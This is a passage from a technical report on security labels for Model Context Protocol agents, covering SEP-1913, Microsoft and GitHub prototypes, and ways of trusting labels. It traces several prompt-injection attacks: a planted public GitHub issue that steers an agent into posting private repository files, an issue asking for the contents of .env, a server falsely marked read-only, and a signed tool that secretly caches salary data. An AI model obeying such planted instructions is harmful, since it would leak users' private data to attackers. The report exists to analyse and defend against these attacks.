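This vocabulary is less precise than the reader sets that Microsoft's researchers used for Alex's email. Priya's message with the sales figures and Marco's message asking for them would both be marked private, but a privateHint does not record that Priya may see the figures and Marco may not. A client could hold both replies or send both, and a cautious client would ask Alex before answering Priya about Priya's own figures.

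The maliciousActivityHint differs from the other four because it would report an attack detector's guess. A server can usually determine whether a repository is private by checking a setting, but no setting shows whether a piece of text is an attack. The hint would pass the detector's mistakes on to the client, so a warning justifies stricter handling, but a missing warning doesn't justify looser handling.

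#### The Python version

The vocabulary changed when developers turned the proposal into code. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) contributed a Python library for SEP-1913 to an experimental MCP repository in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library describes sensitive data by kind, such as health records protected by US law, personal details, financial data and credentials. It has separate fields for the destinations of a tool's input and of its output, and one for how severe the outcome of a call could be. It keeps attribution and the malicious activity hint from the proposal.

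Both changes make policies easier to write. A hospital can decide that health records may go only to its own systems, but with a label such as "medium" it would have to guess what another company meant. Separate destinations also avoid confusing bringing data in with sending it out. But clients have to handle a longer vocabulary, and because kinds of data have no natural order, the label on a summary has to list every kind that went into it.

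The library includes a policy engine, code for passing labels along a chain of tools and a sample clinic server with eight annotated tools. Another example uses the labels to prevent a leak between several agents. These show that developers can build the scheme, but they don't measure how often servers would label real data correctly. The contribution was still open in April 2026.

### Five questions for a new annotation

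The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists five questions to ask of each proposed annotation, and calls them tentative. The post doesn't apply them one by one to SEP-1913, but the proposal does well on some and badly on others.

The flags for private and outside data clearly enable useful client behaviour, because a client can block a call or ask the user when both are present. SEP-1913's three sensitivity levels are weaker, since they don't specify what a client should do differently at "medium" than at "low". The Python library's labels for kinds of data are an improvement here. Attribution would help someone investigating a leak afterwards, and a client could also use it if the user had a list of trusted sources.

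A read-only hint is useless if the client doesn't trust the server, because acting on it means dropping a precaution. Most of SEP-1913's labels add precautions, so they can be useful without that trust. A dishonest server that marks its data private or malicious only makes the client more careful, though this means extra prompts. But a dishonest server can also omit labels, so the client still can't treat unlabelled data from that server as safe.

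The post also discusses whether `_meta` could be used instead. It could if one company runs both the client and the servers, and the post recommends trying ideas in `_meta` before writing a SEP. But GitHub's server has to work with other companies' clients, which will not read a private `_meta` key, so the labels need a standard form.

SEP-1913 is strongest on combinations of tools. The post uses a calendar attack to argue that risk depends on the whole session, not on a single tool. Researchers planted instructions in the description of a calendar event, which left an agent that could also run code on the user's computer open to attack. Neither tool would have been as dangerous alone. Existing hints let a client notice that a session contains a risky pair of tools. SEP-1913 would let it notice that the agent had actually read untrusted or private data, so a user could keep both tools installed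 and be prompted only when it mattered.

The hardest question for SEP-1913 is whether an annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. The post says that an annotation whose value depends on its being true belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tools. A policy that blocks private data from leaving depends on the privateHint being right. Morrow's summary presents the labels as one layer of defence among several, which would make them hints. But the rules for carrying labels forward bind the client as well as the server, and if one client drops a label, the systems after it don't receive it. Authorization systems aren't an obvious alternative, because they decide whether the agent may fetch a document, and an agent working on the user's account usually may.

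### The interest group's open questions

The proposals share an informal home in the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which Morrow and Reichel lead. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The group can recommend changes but cannot make them. Its charter leaves five questions open:

- whether to add annotations that change from one call to the next
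- whether further fixed annotations are worth standardising, and which ones would serve the authors of both servers and clients
- whether to put annotations on a tool's responses as well as its definition
- how annotations should fit with trust, security and human approval
- whether to prefer a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary that developers can extend.

SEP-1913 depends on whether responses can carry annotations, which are its central feature. Tool resolution likewise depends on whether annotations may change between calls. The first version of SEP-1913 and the Python library differ in whether they use a short or a long vocabulary.

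The March post attributes part of the slow progress to a split among users. Developers who want agents to work unattended find confirmation prompts a nuisance and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can do little damage. Large companies want far more annotations than MCP has, and of the two groups, only they have much reason to push for labels.

Under the current Model Context Protocol guidelines, an interest group that wants to pursue an idea can start a working group, which sponsors the SEP and takes it to the core maintainers. An official extension might be quicker than changing the core protocol. The SEP for the Events extension is dated 5 October 2026, and the November index already lists it as final.

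## How do labels travel in the Microsoft and GitHub prototypes?

In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub released experimental software that puts labels in MCP's existing `_meta` field, since MCP had no standard field for them. The software passes the labels between client and server and checks them before a tool runs.

### Labels in `_meta`

Microsoft gives the example of a call that posts a message to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. Shortened, and with names in place of the long user IDs, the request looks like this:

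```
{
  "name": "SendMessageToChannel",
  "arguments": {
    "channelId": "product-news",
    "content": "The new model comes out on Friday"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": "public"
      },
      "$.arguments.content": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": ["Alex", "Priya"]
      }
    }
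  }
}
```

The keys use JSONPath, a standard notation for pointing to a place in a JSON document. `$` means the whole request, and `$.arguments.content` means the text of the message. The request as a whole is untrusted and public, but the text is trusted and only Alex and Priya may read it.

A basic agent with a single context label could not produce this request, because every argument in it would inherit that label. The request fits an agent like FIDES, which can pass along stored text that its model has not read.

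A client doesn't have to label every field. A label also applies to everything inside the part that carries it, so the channel ID here is untrusted and public too. Labels also spread up to any enclosing part that has no label of its own. If only the message text had a label, the whole request would get that label too. Here the request has its own label, which stays "public" even though the text inside is restricted. A policy that checked only the `$` label would miss the restriction.

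Results use the same format. Requests carry labels so that a server can work out the result's label from the labels on the arguments and whatever it consulted while running. A search tool that searched only a public folder could return a less restrictive label than one that also opened a payroll file. The client can't work out the result's label itself because it can't observe what the tool searched.

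### A policy that checks who is in the channel

Servers can also publish policies in the `_meta` field of a tool's definition, as text or as a reference to a well-known policy. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, the policy language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent. A policy receives the request with its labels and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", which refers the decision to a person.

Microsoft added two functions to Rego. One finds the label that applies to any part of a request. The other lets a policy call tools on the server, provided they are read-only and don't reach outside systems, so that running a check has no side effects. The Teams policy needs the second function because the request contains the channel's ID but not its members. The policy applies four rules in order:

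1. If the `$` label is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of members and remove everyone who may read the text. If nobody is left, allow the message.
3. If somebody is left, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.
4. If none of these rules gives an answer, deny the call.

The example request came from an untrusted context, so the first rule does not apply and the outcome depends on who is in the channel.

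| Context | Members of the channel | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya | Allow (rule 2) |
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | Ask, naming Marco (rule 3) |
| Untrusted | Unknown, because the lookup failed | Deny (rule 4) |
| Trusted | Anyone | Allow (rule 1) |

The first rule allows the agent to send a message to people who aren't on the message's reader list. This is robust declassification, because a planted instruction can't have prompted the release if the context is trusted. If the context is untrusted, an attacker could have prompted the release instead of the user, so the policy requires the user's approval.

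Like the permitted flow rule, the policy never checks the integrity of the text itself, so a stranger's false notice can pass. It also has no rule for text labelled "public". Unless Microsoft's label function converts that value into a list of people, the policy will treat every member as unauthorised and ask the user before posting public text.

### The labels on GitHub's data

GitHub's MCP server adds labels to its results only if the client's configuration includes the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. In Microsoft's summary, files and issues from public repositories are labelled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labelled private and trusted. The server's code makes finer distinctions, according to its Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev.

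| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commits | Trusted only in private repositories | Same as the repository |
| Issues | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Logs of automated builds and tests | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Branches, tags and published releases | Trusted | Same as the repository |
| Draft releases | Trusted | Private |
| List of a repository's collaborators | Trusted | Private |
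| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private |

Most of these rules depend on who could have written the data. Only people with write access can create branches and releases, so both are labeled trusted even in public repositories. Build logs are untrusted because they repeat text from downloads and proposed changes. Files in public repositories are untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them through pull requests. That rule doesn't account for the maintainers' review, so code in a carefully run public project gets the same integrity label as a stranger's comment.

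Microsoft's summary treats issues in private repositories as trusted, but the code labels them untrusted. Suppose an agent reads a private issue and then wants to post on a public page. A policy like the one for Teams allows the post if the issue is trusted and prompts the user if it is untrusted. The untrusted label protects a company against a contractor who can open issues in its private repositories. It also makes the context of an agent working from a team's private to-do list untrusted as soon as the agent opens the list.

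For private data, the server sends only the word "private", without a list of readers. When the data is about to leave, the client has to look up on GitHub who can read the repository. This keeps the labels short and the list of readers current. But if an agent has read files from two private repositories, the client must keep track of which two, because "private" alone doesn't identify the people who may read both.

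A search across many repositories returns one label for the whole result, and that label is private if any match comes from a private repository. According to the documentation, no other label would be safe, because all the matches enter the same conversation and the model can copy any of them anywhere. Separate labels might lead a client to release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private data. A single label is right for an agent that reads the whole result, but too strict for one like FIDES that can hide some of the items. The documentation acknowledges that separate labels would be useful for such agents, and Microsoft expects finer labels to make them more capable.

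An empty search result is always labeled public and untrusted because it contains no repository data. But if the search covered private repositories, an empty result reveals that nothing in them matched. This is a small example of the implicit flows that Denning described.

The server sometimes sends no label. To label a file, it has to look up whether the repository is private, and that lookup can fail. When it failed, an early version of the code labelled the file as public. In May, gokhanarkan (2026), a developer working on the server, changed the code to return the file without a label. A missing label is better than a false one, but the client needs a rule for handling it. If the client keeps its existing context label, it may treat a private file as public.

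In that change, the server stores the label under the key `ifc`, whereas Microsoft's example uses `com.github.ifc/labels`. A client that looks for only one of the two keys will miss labels stored under the other.

### Two clients that read the labels

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for labels. Users turn it on by setting `FIDES_IFC=true` when they start the program. The client keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call as the `$` label. The client also has built-in policies for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and shows the user a dialog when a call violates a policy. Label support doesn't yet cover all of that server's tools or extend to other MCP servers.

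In the Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer adds a configuration object to an agent, and the framework runs its own code before and after every tool call. After a call, the code reads the labels on the result, moves untrusted content into variables (unless the developer has turned this off) and updates the context label. Before a call, it compares the context label with two settings on the tool. `accepts_untrusted` controls whether the tool may run after the agent has read untrusted data. `max_allowed_confidentiality` sets the most private context in which the tool may run, so a tool that posts public comments would have its limit set to "public".

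The framework's three confidentiality levels are public, private and "user identity", which covers personal details and credentials. Like SEP-1913's levels, these are less precise than reader lists.

Microsoft's documentation describes three ways to label what a tool returns. The framework first looks for a label on each item. If it finds none, it uses an integrity label the developer has set for the whole tool. If that is missing too, the result takes the join of the labels on the tool's inputs. This last rule suits a tool that summarises text it has received, but not one that fetches web pages, because a trusted address can lead to a hostile page.

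For tools that a developer forgets to label, Microsoft's May 2026 announcement of the feature gives the default as trusted and public, while the documentation gives it as untrusted and public. The documentation calls its version "secure-by-default", which is true for prompt injection but not for leaks, because both versions treat the unlabelled data as public. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the framework will not stop the agent from posting salaries on a public page.

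When a call breaks a policy, the framework can refuse it, ask the user, or let it through and record it in the audit log. A company can use this last mode to see which legitimate calls the policies would block before it enforces them. The feature works only for agents written in Python, and Microsoft plans a .NET version.

Labels in `_meta` are reliable only if the model can't write them. In June, eavanvalkenburg (2026), in *Python*, proposed changing the framework to remove any `_meta` the model has written into an MCP call and keep what the surrounding software adds. The proposal covers metadata in general, but for labels it would prevent a model that had followed a planted instruction from marking its request to a server as trusted.

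### A gateway for servers without labels

Most MCP servers send no labels. Microsoft has therefore released an open-source gateway, a program that sits between the client and ordinary servers and adds labels and policies to the messages. Someone has to supply three things for each tool:

- an output schema, which describes the structure of the tool's results
- a Python function that works out the labels on a result from the labels on the arguments
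- a Rego policy, which can be one of several built-in policies.

For a mail tool, the schema would show where each message lists its sender and recipients, and the function could turn those names into a reader list. The gateway needs this information to produce the labels {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco} from the earlier example, because no mailbox setting specifies who may read a particular email. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which give agents access to email and Teams. The gateway can also evaluate policies for a client that has no Rego interpreter.

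Writing three items for every tool is a lot of work for a company that uses dozens of servers, and somebody must revise them when a server changes its output.

GitHub has a similar gateway for Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in automated jobs. According to pkg.go.dev, the gateway keeps a set of secrecy and integrity tags for each agent. When an agent reads data, the gateway can add the data's secrecy tags to the agent's own.

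#### Inferring labels from tool annotations

As a cheaper alternative, Microsoft suggests inferring labels and policies from the annotations that servers already publish:

| Annotations on the tool | Policy |
|---|---|
| Read-only, no outside systems | Always allow |
| Read-only, reaches outside systems | Allow if every argument is public |
| Destructive | Ask the user |

Vaughan found a gap in clients that approve every read-only tool. The second rule closes it, because a web address containing a private figure is a private argument.

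The client assumes that every argument may have influenced the results and labels them accordingly. It also marks results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login as private.

These labels are safe but crude. GitHub's server requires a login for an agent to work on a user's account, so the client would mark even a public issue as private. An agent that had read the issue could then reply to it only with the user's approval. Microsoft offers the three policies only as examples, and they also don't cover tools that add something without deleting anything, such as the tool that posts a comment. The GitHub attack needs this type of tool. A client that follows MCP's cautious defaults will also treat every unannotated tool as destructive and ask the user about each call.

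### Tracing the GitHub attack

In Microsoft's version of the GitHub attack, a user called Alex Murphy has access to the private repository contoso/core. An outsider, Sofia Garcia, opens an issue in a public repository that asks for information from contoso/core to be posted in a comment. Alex runs Copilot CLI with labels switched on and asks it to deal with the open issues.

| Message | Label on the message | Context label afterwards |
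|---|---|---|
| 1. Alex gives the agent the task | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| 2. The client asks GitHub's server for the issues | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| 3. The server returns the issues, including Sofia's | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| 4. The client asks for a file from contoso/core | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| 5. The server returns the file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
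| 6. The model asks to post the file in a comment on the public issue | Untrusted, private | The client stops the call |

At message 4 the model is already following Sofia's instructions, but the client allows the request because reading a file reveals nothing to Sofia and the request contains nothing private. The file's trusted label at message 5 doesn't restore trust in the context, because the join keeps the stricter value for each part. At message 6 the policy blocks the comment before it reaches GitHub's server, because an agent that has read both untrusted and private data may not post to a public place.

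Copilot CLI then shows Alex a dialog, and the leak will still happen if Alex approves the call without reading the dialog. But this may be the only dialog Alex sees during the task, and Microsoft suggests that such dialogs could show where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access. An Agent Framework developer can instead refuse the call.

The policy only prevents leaks. Microsoft points out that an agent working only on public repositories can finish without interruptions. That includes an agent that has followed a planted instruction there, so Sofia's issue could still make Alex's agent post a false comment in the public repository.

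The Agent Framework's example has an extra rule against this kind of attack. Its planted issue looks like a report of a failed build on macOS, but ends with instructions for the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post the contents in a comment. The framework blocks the comment because reading the file made the context private. If the instructions had been to overwrite a file, the framework would have blocked that too, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept an untrusted context.

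A programmer who wants to publish a fix from a private repository fares slightly better than under SEP-1913. If the agent reads only the private code, its context stays trusted, and a policy like the one for Teams lets it publish without the programmer's approval. But the agent will probably also open the public code it has to change. That code is untrusted, so the programmer then has to approve the call.

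### Progress since the prototypes

GitHub now labels results from more of its tools. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the server's 18 May version, which had labelling rules for four kinds of result: files, lists of issues, search results and the user's profile. Version 1.3.0 added thirteen more, including rules for build logs, releases and security alerts. Each label still applies to a whole result.

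In July, GitHub (2026) announced that its server supported the new version of MCP before the official release. Requests in that version are self-contained, and the prototypes already fit this design because the client keeps the context label and sends it with every call.

Microsoft also promised to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol. The Model Context Protocol index, with entries dated up to September 2026, contains no such proposal. The index lists only accepted and final SEPs, so Microsoft may have filed a draft that doesn't appear there.

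Any draft would overlap with SEP-1913. Microsoft's format adds reader lists, separate labels for individual arguments, and policies that servers can publish, while SEP-1913's flags and levels are easier for a server to fill in. GitHub's server has so far kept its labels fairly simple, with two values for integrity and two for confidentiality.

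## Who should assign the labels, and why should a client believe them?

In the Microsoft and GitHub prototypes, labels come from a server, a gateway's configuration or a developer's settings, and the policy engine accepts them as given. When MCP's developers added tool annotations, they argued over whether a client should trust those supplied by a server, according to the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked what a client would do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

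The specification settled on the current compromise, in which annotations are only hints and each client decides how much weight to give them. The post, written a year later, defends this by arguing that a policy engine can use an imperfect hint if it compares the hint with other signals. For example, a client could accept a server's "read-only" hint more readily if the access token it gave the server only permits reading. For a hard guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox.

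A false hint is easy to produce. In *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (sammorrowdrums) describes copying the code of GitHub's official server and marking all 82 tools as read-only, including those that merge pull requests and delete branches. The change took about ten minutes, and the altered server still passed all the original tests. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools could then delete a branch without asking anyone.

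### The server's author

A server's author usually knows the most about its data. For example, GitHub's server can look up whether a repository is private, and its developers only have to write the labeling rule once for every client to benefit.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that MCP require labels from servers instead of leaving them optional. Each server would declare at least what its tools can do, whether its data is sensitive and whether its outputs are verified or untrusted. A label could also be "unsure", which would prompt the client to ask the user.

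Doshi and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to a colleague. If the details of each event carried a label restricting them to its attendees, the client could keep the appointment out of the email. Doshi and colleagues checked this design in Alloy, a language for modelling software. Alloy quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data without the design's policies, but found none within the limits of its search once they were added. They had not yet built the policy engine for a real agent.

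Server authors know less about where other people will run their servers. The Model Context Protocol post points out that "external" may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine. Authors can also lie, as Morrow showed. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but in an open market would have to use only trusted vendors or have someone certify the labels first.

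### An administrator with a gateway

SAMOS, a system from Brown University, lets the people who deploy a server add or correct its labels. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes it as a gateway that handles every call between the client and its servers. Each tool has one confidentiality label for what it reads and another for where it writes, and each label is either "high" or "low". Optional annotations list the network addresses, folders and programs the tool may use, and an administrator can turn these into restrictions on the server's container.

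A session starts low unless the user declares it high, and each tool call updates its level. In the GitHub attack, the agent reads a public issue, which marks the session as public. When the planted instructions then direct the agent to a private repository, SAMOS refuses the call. Copilot CLI allows the same read and blocks the later attempt to post. SAMOS keeps the private data from reaching the model, so the model can't leak it, but this would also stop a programmer who wanted the agent to consult private code while answering a public issue.

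In a confidentiality lattice, an agent that has read public data may then read private data. SAMOS's refusal to allow this makes sense only if "public" also means "anyone could have written this", so its single label has to cover integrity as well as confidentiality. A single label works badly for a mailbox, where a stranger's email is both private and untrusted.

Labelling whole tools has the same drawback as MCP's hints, because one GitHub tool reads files from both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the repository's status with each result, which makes the server's author responsible for the labels again, or splitting it into public and private tools and relying on the model to choose correctly.

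An administrator knows which data the company considers secret and which recipients are employees. But if administrators assign the labels, every company has to repeat work a server's author could do once, and Microsoft's gateway needs even more set-up for each tool. Ntousakis calls manual annotation the main limitation of SAMOS, because it may not scale and different deployments may label the same tool differently. SAMOS also assumes that the tools themselves are honest. Its only test was the GitHub attack, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown.

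### The client's defaults

A client can also treat anything without a label as untrusted and private. This requires no work from servers or administrators, and a hostile server can't influence it. But the client can't tell an unlabelled payroll file from an unlabelled public web page, so the user gets extra prompts and blocked tasks. This tempts developers to relax the defaults, as Microsoft did when its Agent Framework treated unlabelled data as public.

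### Program analysis

Software could work out the labels from the server's code. Researchers at IBM Research describe a system that identifies what an MCP-based agent can do from its source code and libraries, and adds details from its deployment settings. It then runs the agent and monitors network traffic and files to check the inferred labels.

Running a server's code can reveal vulnerabilities that reading it misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested an analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. When the analyser only read the code, it flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones. When it ran the servers in a sandbox and watched their behaviour, it flagged all nine.

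Automated analysis is also fast. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers in 255 hours, or about 75 seconds per tool. At that rate, a company could check 40 tools in under an hour and repeat the check whenever a server changed.

Checking a server works much less well when its author is hiding something. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, wrote 52 versions of ordinary tools with malicious code inside. After they disguised the code, a scan that read it flagged one version. A test that called each tool three times flagged 28, but missed many that acted only at a particular time or on a particular input. Morrow's altered server likewise adds a tool that steals credentials three minutes after starting, after a check at installation would have finished. The user of a remote server can't confirm that the operator is running the published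 code.

Even an honest server's code shows only what a tool can do. It might show that the tool reads a sales folder, but not that Priya is allowed to see the figures and Marco isn't.

### A model

Some labels depend on what the text means. A calendar event titled "Treatment appointment" is sensitive because of what the words imply, and the calendar may have no setting that records this. A language model can recognise that the title is sensitive, but Doshi and colleagues warn that it may also miss a sensitive title or block a harmless one.

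Other systems label tools from their written descriptions. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes software that extracts each parameter, determines whether it contains data or only points to it, and traces which inputs affect the result. The software then assigns labels by fixed rules that take into account whether the tool is local or remote and whether it reads or writes.

A description is easier to obtain than source code, but the server's author wrote it. If the author doesn't mention that a tool sends data elsewhere, the labels will leave it out too. A description can also contain instructions. Morrow changed one line of a tool's description to tell models to prefer that tool over similar ones, and a line like that could target a model that assigns labels. A model's judgement is therefore better suited to adding restrictions than to lifting them.

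### The user

Only the user knows what a task is for, and sometimes only the user knows whether a particular person may see the result. For example, Alex can decide that Marco should have the sales figures this week, although no file or setting records that decision. SAMOS uses this knowledge by letting a user declare a whole session high. Doshi and colleagues would let users confirm uncertain labels and decide whether private information belongs in an email.

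But users can't inspect a server's code, and they tire of questions. They rarely turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which suggests that few seek out extra controls. It makes more sense to ask them about a particular recipient than to have them label every email in a mailbox.

### Restrictions from anyone, permissions only from a trusted source

As with the read-only hint, a client needs to believe a server's label before dropping a safeguard, but not before adding one. A false "public" or "trusted" label could allow a leak or an attack, while a false "secret" or "untrusted" label only makes the client too careful. The specification doesn't state this as a general rule for data labels; it is an inference from how joins work.

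For a server it doesn't trust, a client could use

label = client's default ⊔ server's claim

The join can only keep the default or make it stricter. For a trusted server, the claim would replace the default.

| Client's default | Server's claim | Label if the client doesn't trust the server | Label if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted, public | Private | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |
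| Untrusted, public | Trusted | Untrusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Untrusted, private | Private | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Untrusted, private | Public | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, public |

The last two rows show a limit of the rule. If the default is already as strict as possible, claims from untrusted servers never change anything. They help only where the default is lax, as in a client that treats unlabelled data as public. There, an honest but untrusted server would prevent a leak by marking its payroll results "private".

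A client can make full use of a server's reader list only if it trusts the server. A list of {Alex, Priya} excludes Marco, but it also permits the client to send the data to Priya. If the client's default list is {Alex}, joining the two lists gives {Alex}, so Priya is still excluded. To send her the data, the client has to believe the server that she may read it.

The rule also lets a hostile server obstruct work. Suppose Alex installs a weather server that marks every forecast private and untrusted. Once the model has read one forecast, the context label is at the top of the lattice, and Alex's agent can't post to a public page or pay a bill without approval. These labels affect the tools of every other server in the session, whereas an ordinary fault in the weather server would affect only the forecasts. An honest server author may cause the same trouble by marking everything private to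 avoid blame for leaks.

FIDES would limit the damage by putting the forecast in a variable, so the label would spread only if the model read the contents. A client could also tell Alex which server had raised the label, so that Alex could remove it. Extra prompts are a harder problem because people learn to approve them without reading. Each approval removes a restriction, so a server that over-labels for long enough could weaken the protection as well as the agent's usefulness.

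Trust can also be limited to particular claims. A client can reasonably believe GitHub about whether a repository is public, because GitHub controls that setting. The client doesn't also have to believe that a comment in the repository is honest.

### What a signature adds

Package registries such as npm and PyPI, where programmers download other people's code, began with few checks. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) recount how malicious packages pushed the registries towards signatures, publisher verification and reputation systems. For MCP, Gaire and colleagues recommend signing packages or tool definitions and recording where each piece of context came from.

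A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these exact bytes. It would stop someone between GitHub and the client from changing "private" to "public", and it would let an investigator trace a false label to its signer, but it would not make the label true. Aun and colleagues cite XZ, a widely used compression tool whose maintainer-signed releases contained a hidden backdoor.

Attestation gives evidence about what a computer is running. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that checks tool calls inside a sealed part of the processor. The processor encrypts the memory there, so even the machine's operator can't read or change it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the code and policy inside. An outside auditor can use this to confirm that the gateway applied the approved policy to each decision, without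 relying on the operator's logs.

Siddique points out that this doesn't show that the policy is right. It also depends on the chip maker and on nobody tampering with the machine. The TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from fully patched systems with a device costing under $1,000. cMCP's evidence currently covers the calls and the gateway's decisions but not the tool server's response, so it doesn't support a label in that response. The project plans to extend the evidence to the server. That could answer Morrow's complaint about remote servers, since a user could check which code was running, though someone would still have to read that code.

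### Clearance for a whole server

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes a gateway for agents and wanted to connect it to Google's mail and calendar servers. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes that each server publish a short signed document stating its clearance, the most sensitive class of data it may handle. In the hospital version, the levels run from public and internal to health information and sensitive health information.

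Before using a server, the client fetches this document and checks the signature against a list of keys that its own organisation has approved. The list also specifies which levels each key may vouch for. A server with a valid signature from a key approved only for "internal" therefore can't obtain clearance for health records. Finally the client checks that

rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(level the call requires)

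A server cleared for health information can handle internal data but not sensitive health information. The document can also name the web addresses it applies to, so that another server can't reuse it.

Even after admitting a server, the client permits only the tools on its own list for that server and refuses any others, even if the server advertises them. If an email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox and the deletion tool isn't on the list, the client refuses the agent's call before sending anything to the mail server. In the stricter edition of Enclawed's software, a failed clearance check blocks the connection, while in the open edition it produces a warning.

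In Metere's largest test, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names to get past the list and 14,378 forged clearance documents. The client rejected them all, but this is limited evidence of security because the client accepts only exact matches to the listed names and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of attacks, also written by a language model, was more informative because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a document to its server's address.

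The scheme also depends on other companies joining it. Google publishes no clearance document, so Enclawed's connection to Google skips that check and relies on a configuration that Enclawed has signed, which in practice leaves the decision to the administrator. Once the client has admitted a server, the scheme doesn't stop that server from misusing data it receives through a permitted tool. Clearance limits what the client sends and gives it no reason to trust the server's responses.

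### Labelling what a tool remembers

Aun and colleagues built an attack from a correctly signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool sends each scan to an outside service that the company has cleared for finance data. In one call, the agent gives the tool a salary sheet labelled "hr", and the tool secretly keeps a copy. In a later call, the agent gives the tool an invoice, and the tool sends the salary sheet along with it. The tool's reply is labelled "finance", because the invoice was the only input to that call.

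Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and destinations a tool may use, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed this attack in every trial under all seven configurations. Labels fail here because CaMeL and FIDES label a reply mainly from the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. The formal rule in FIDES also counts any stored item the tool may have read, but it works only if somebody knows that the tool is storing the item.

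Aun and colleagues control what the tool can see instead of trying to judge its code. Their system, called germline execution, starts each tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For every call it creates disposable copies of that process, and each copy receives only the data that its destination may see. Suppose one call includes both the invoice and the salary sheet:

1. A copy holding only the invoice runs, and the system delivers its request to the outside service.
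2. A copy holding both documents runs and returns the answer to the agent. If it also tries to contact the outside service, the system compares the request with the earlier one but doesn't deliver it.
3. The system destroys both copies. Anything the tool needs to remember goes into storage that the system keeps and labels.

The result then gets the label

output = inputs ⊔ clearances of outside services that replied ⊔ stored data

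The middle term covers services that store data between calls. A service cleared for finance data may repeat any finance data it has received, so its reply has to carry the finance label whatever the current request contained. If the tool stores something from an "hr" document and retrieves it during a call with only public inputs, the result is still labelled "hr" and the policy engine can refuse to publish it.

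The company's policy supplies the labels and clearances. The tool's author supplies only a list of the destinations the tool uses, and a false list can change how many copies run but not what any destination receives. As with the tightening rule, a hostile party's claims can waste resources but can't grant permission.

The researchers planted random marker strings in protected files and ran 51 attacks three times each against several defences.

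| Defence | Runs that leaked, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 |
| Signature and labels on each reply | 108 |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the inputs | 9 |
| Separate copies for different destinations | 0 |

Labels alone made little difference because most of the tools sent the data out without involving the agent. The zero-leak result also held for 91 further attacks that a language model helped generate. The researchers designed all the attacks and could detect only leaks that contained their markers. They also prove that the design prevents such leaks, provided that the copies stay isolated, the company's labels are right, and nobody uses timing to pass information.

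The same problem affected CaMeL. Aun and colleagues used hand-written plans in which a tool's reply included a private email from an earlier call. CaMeL labelled that reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, even in strict mode. Sending the email directly would have failed the policy check. The attack worked only because the person deploying CaMeL had listed the tool as having no side effects, which is another label that CaMeL could not check.

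Germline execution adds little delay for an agent that already waits seconds for a model. Typical calls to four ordinary MCP servers took 39 to 110 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 18 without protection, and returned the same results apart from the current time. Tools that keep notes in their own memory would have to be changed to use the system's storage.

The company can't copy a remote server, so the system can only give the server's replies the strictest label that its clearance implies. In one very small test, a remote tool leaked two markers under ordinary labels and none under the strict ones. But the strict labels also blocked three public posts involving an honest remote tool, while the ordinary labels blocked one.

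The method works for confidentiality because the label depends on the tool's inputs, which the company controls. Inputs alone can't establish integrity, because a malicious tool can receive a trustworthy invoice and return a false total or a planted instruction. A "trusted" label on its output therefore still requires confidence in whoever wrote the code. Even the confidentiality labels can't be computed until someone at the company marks the salary sheet as "hr".

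## Do labels survive models, memory, other servers and other agents?

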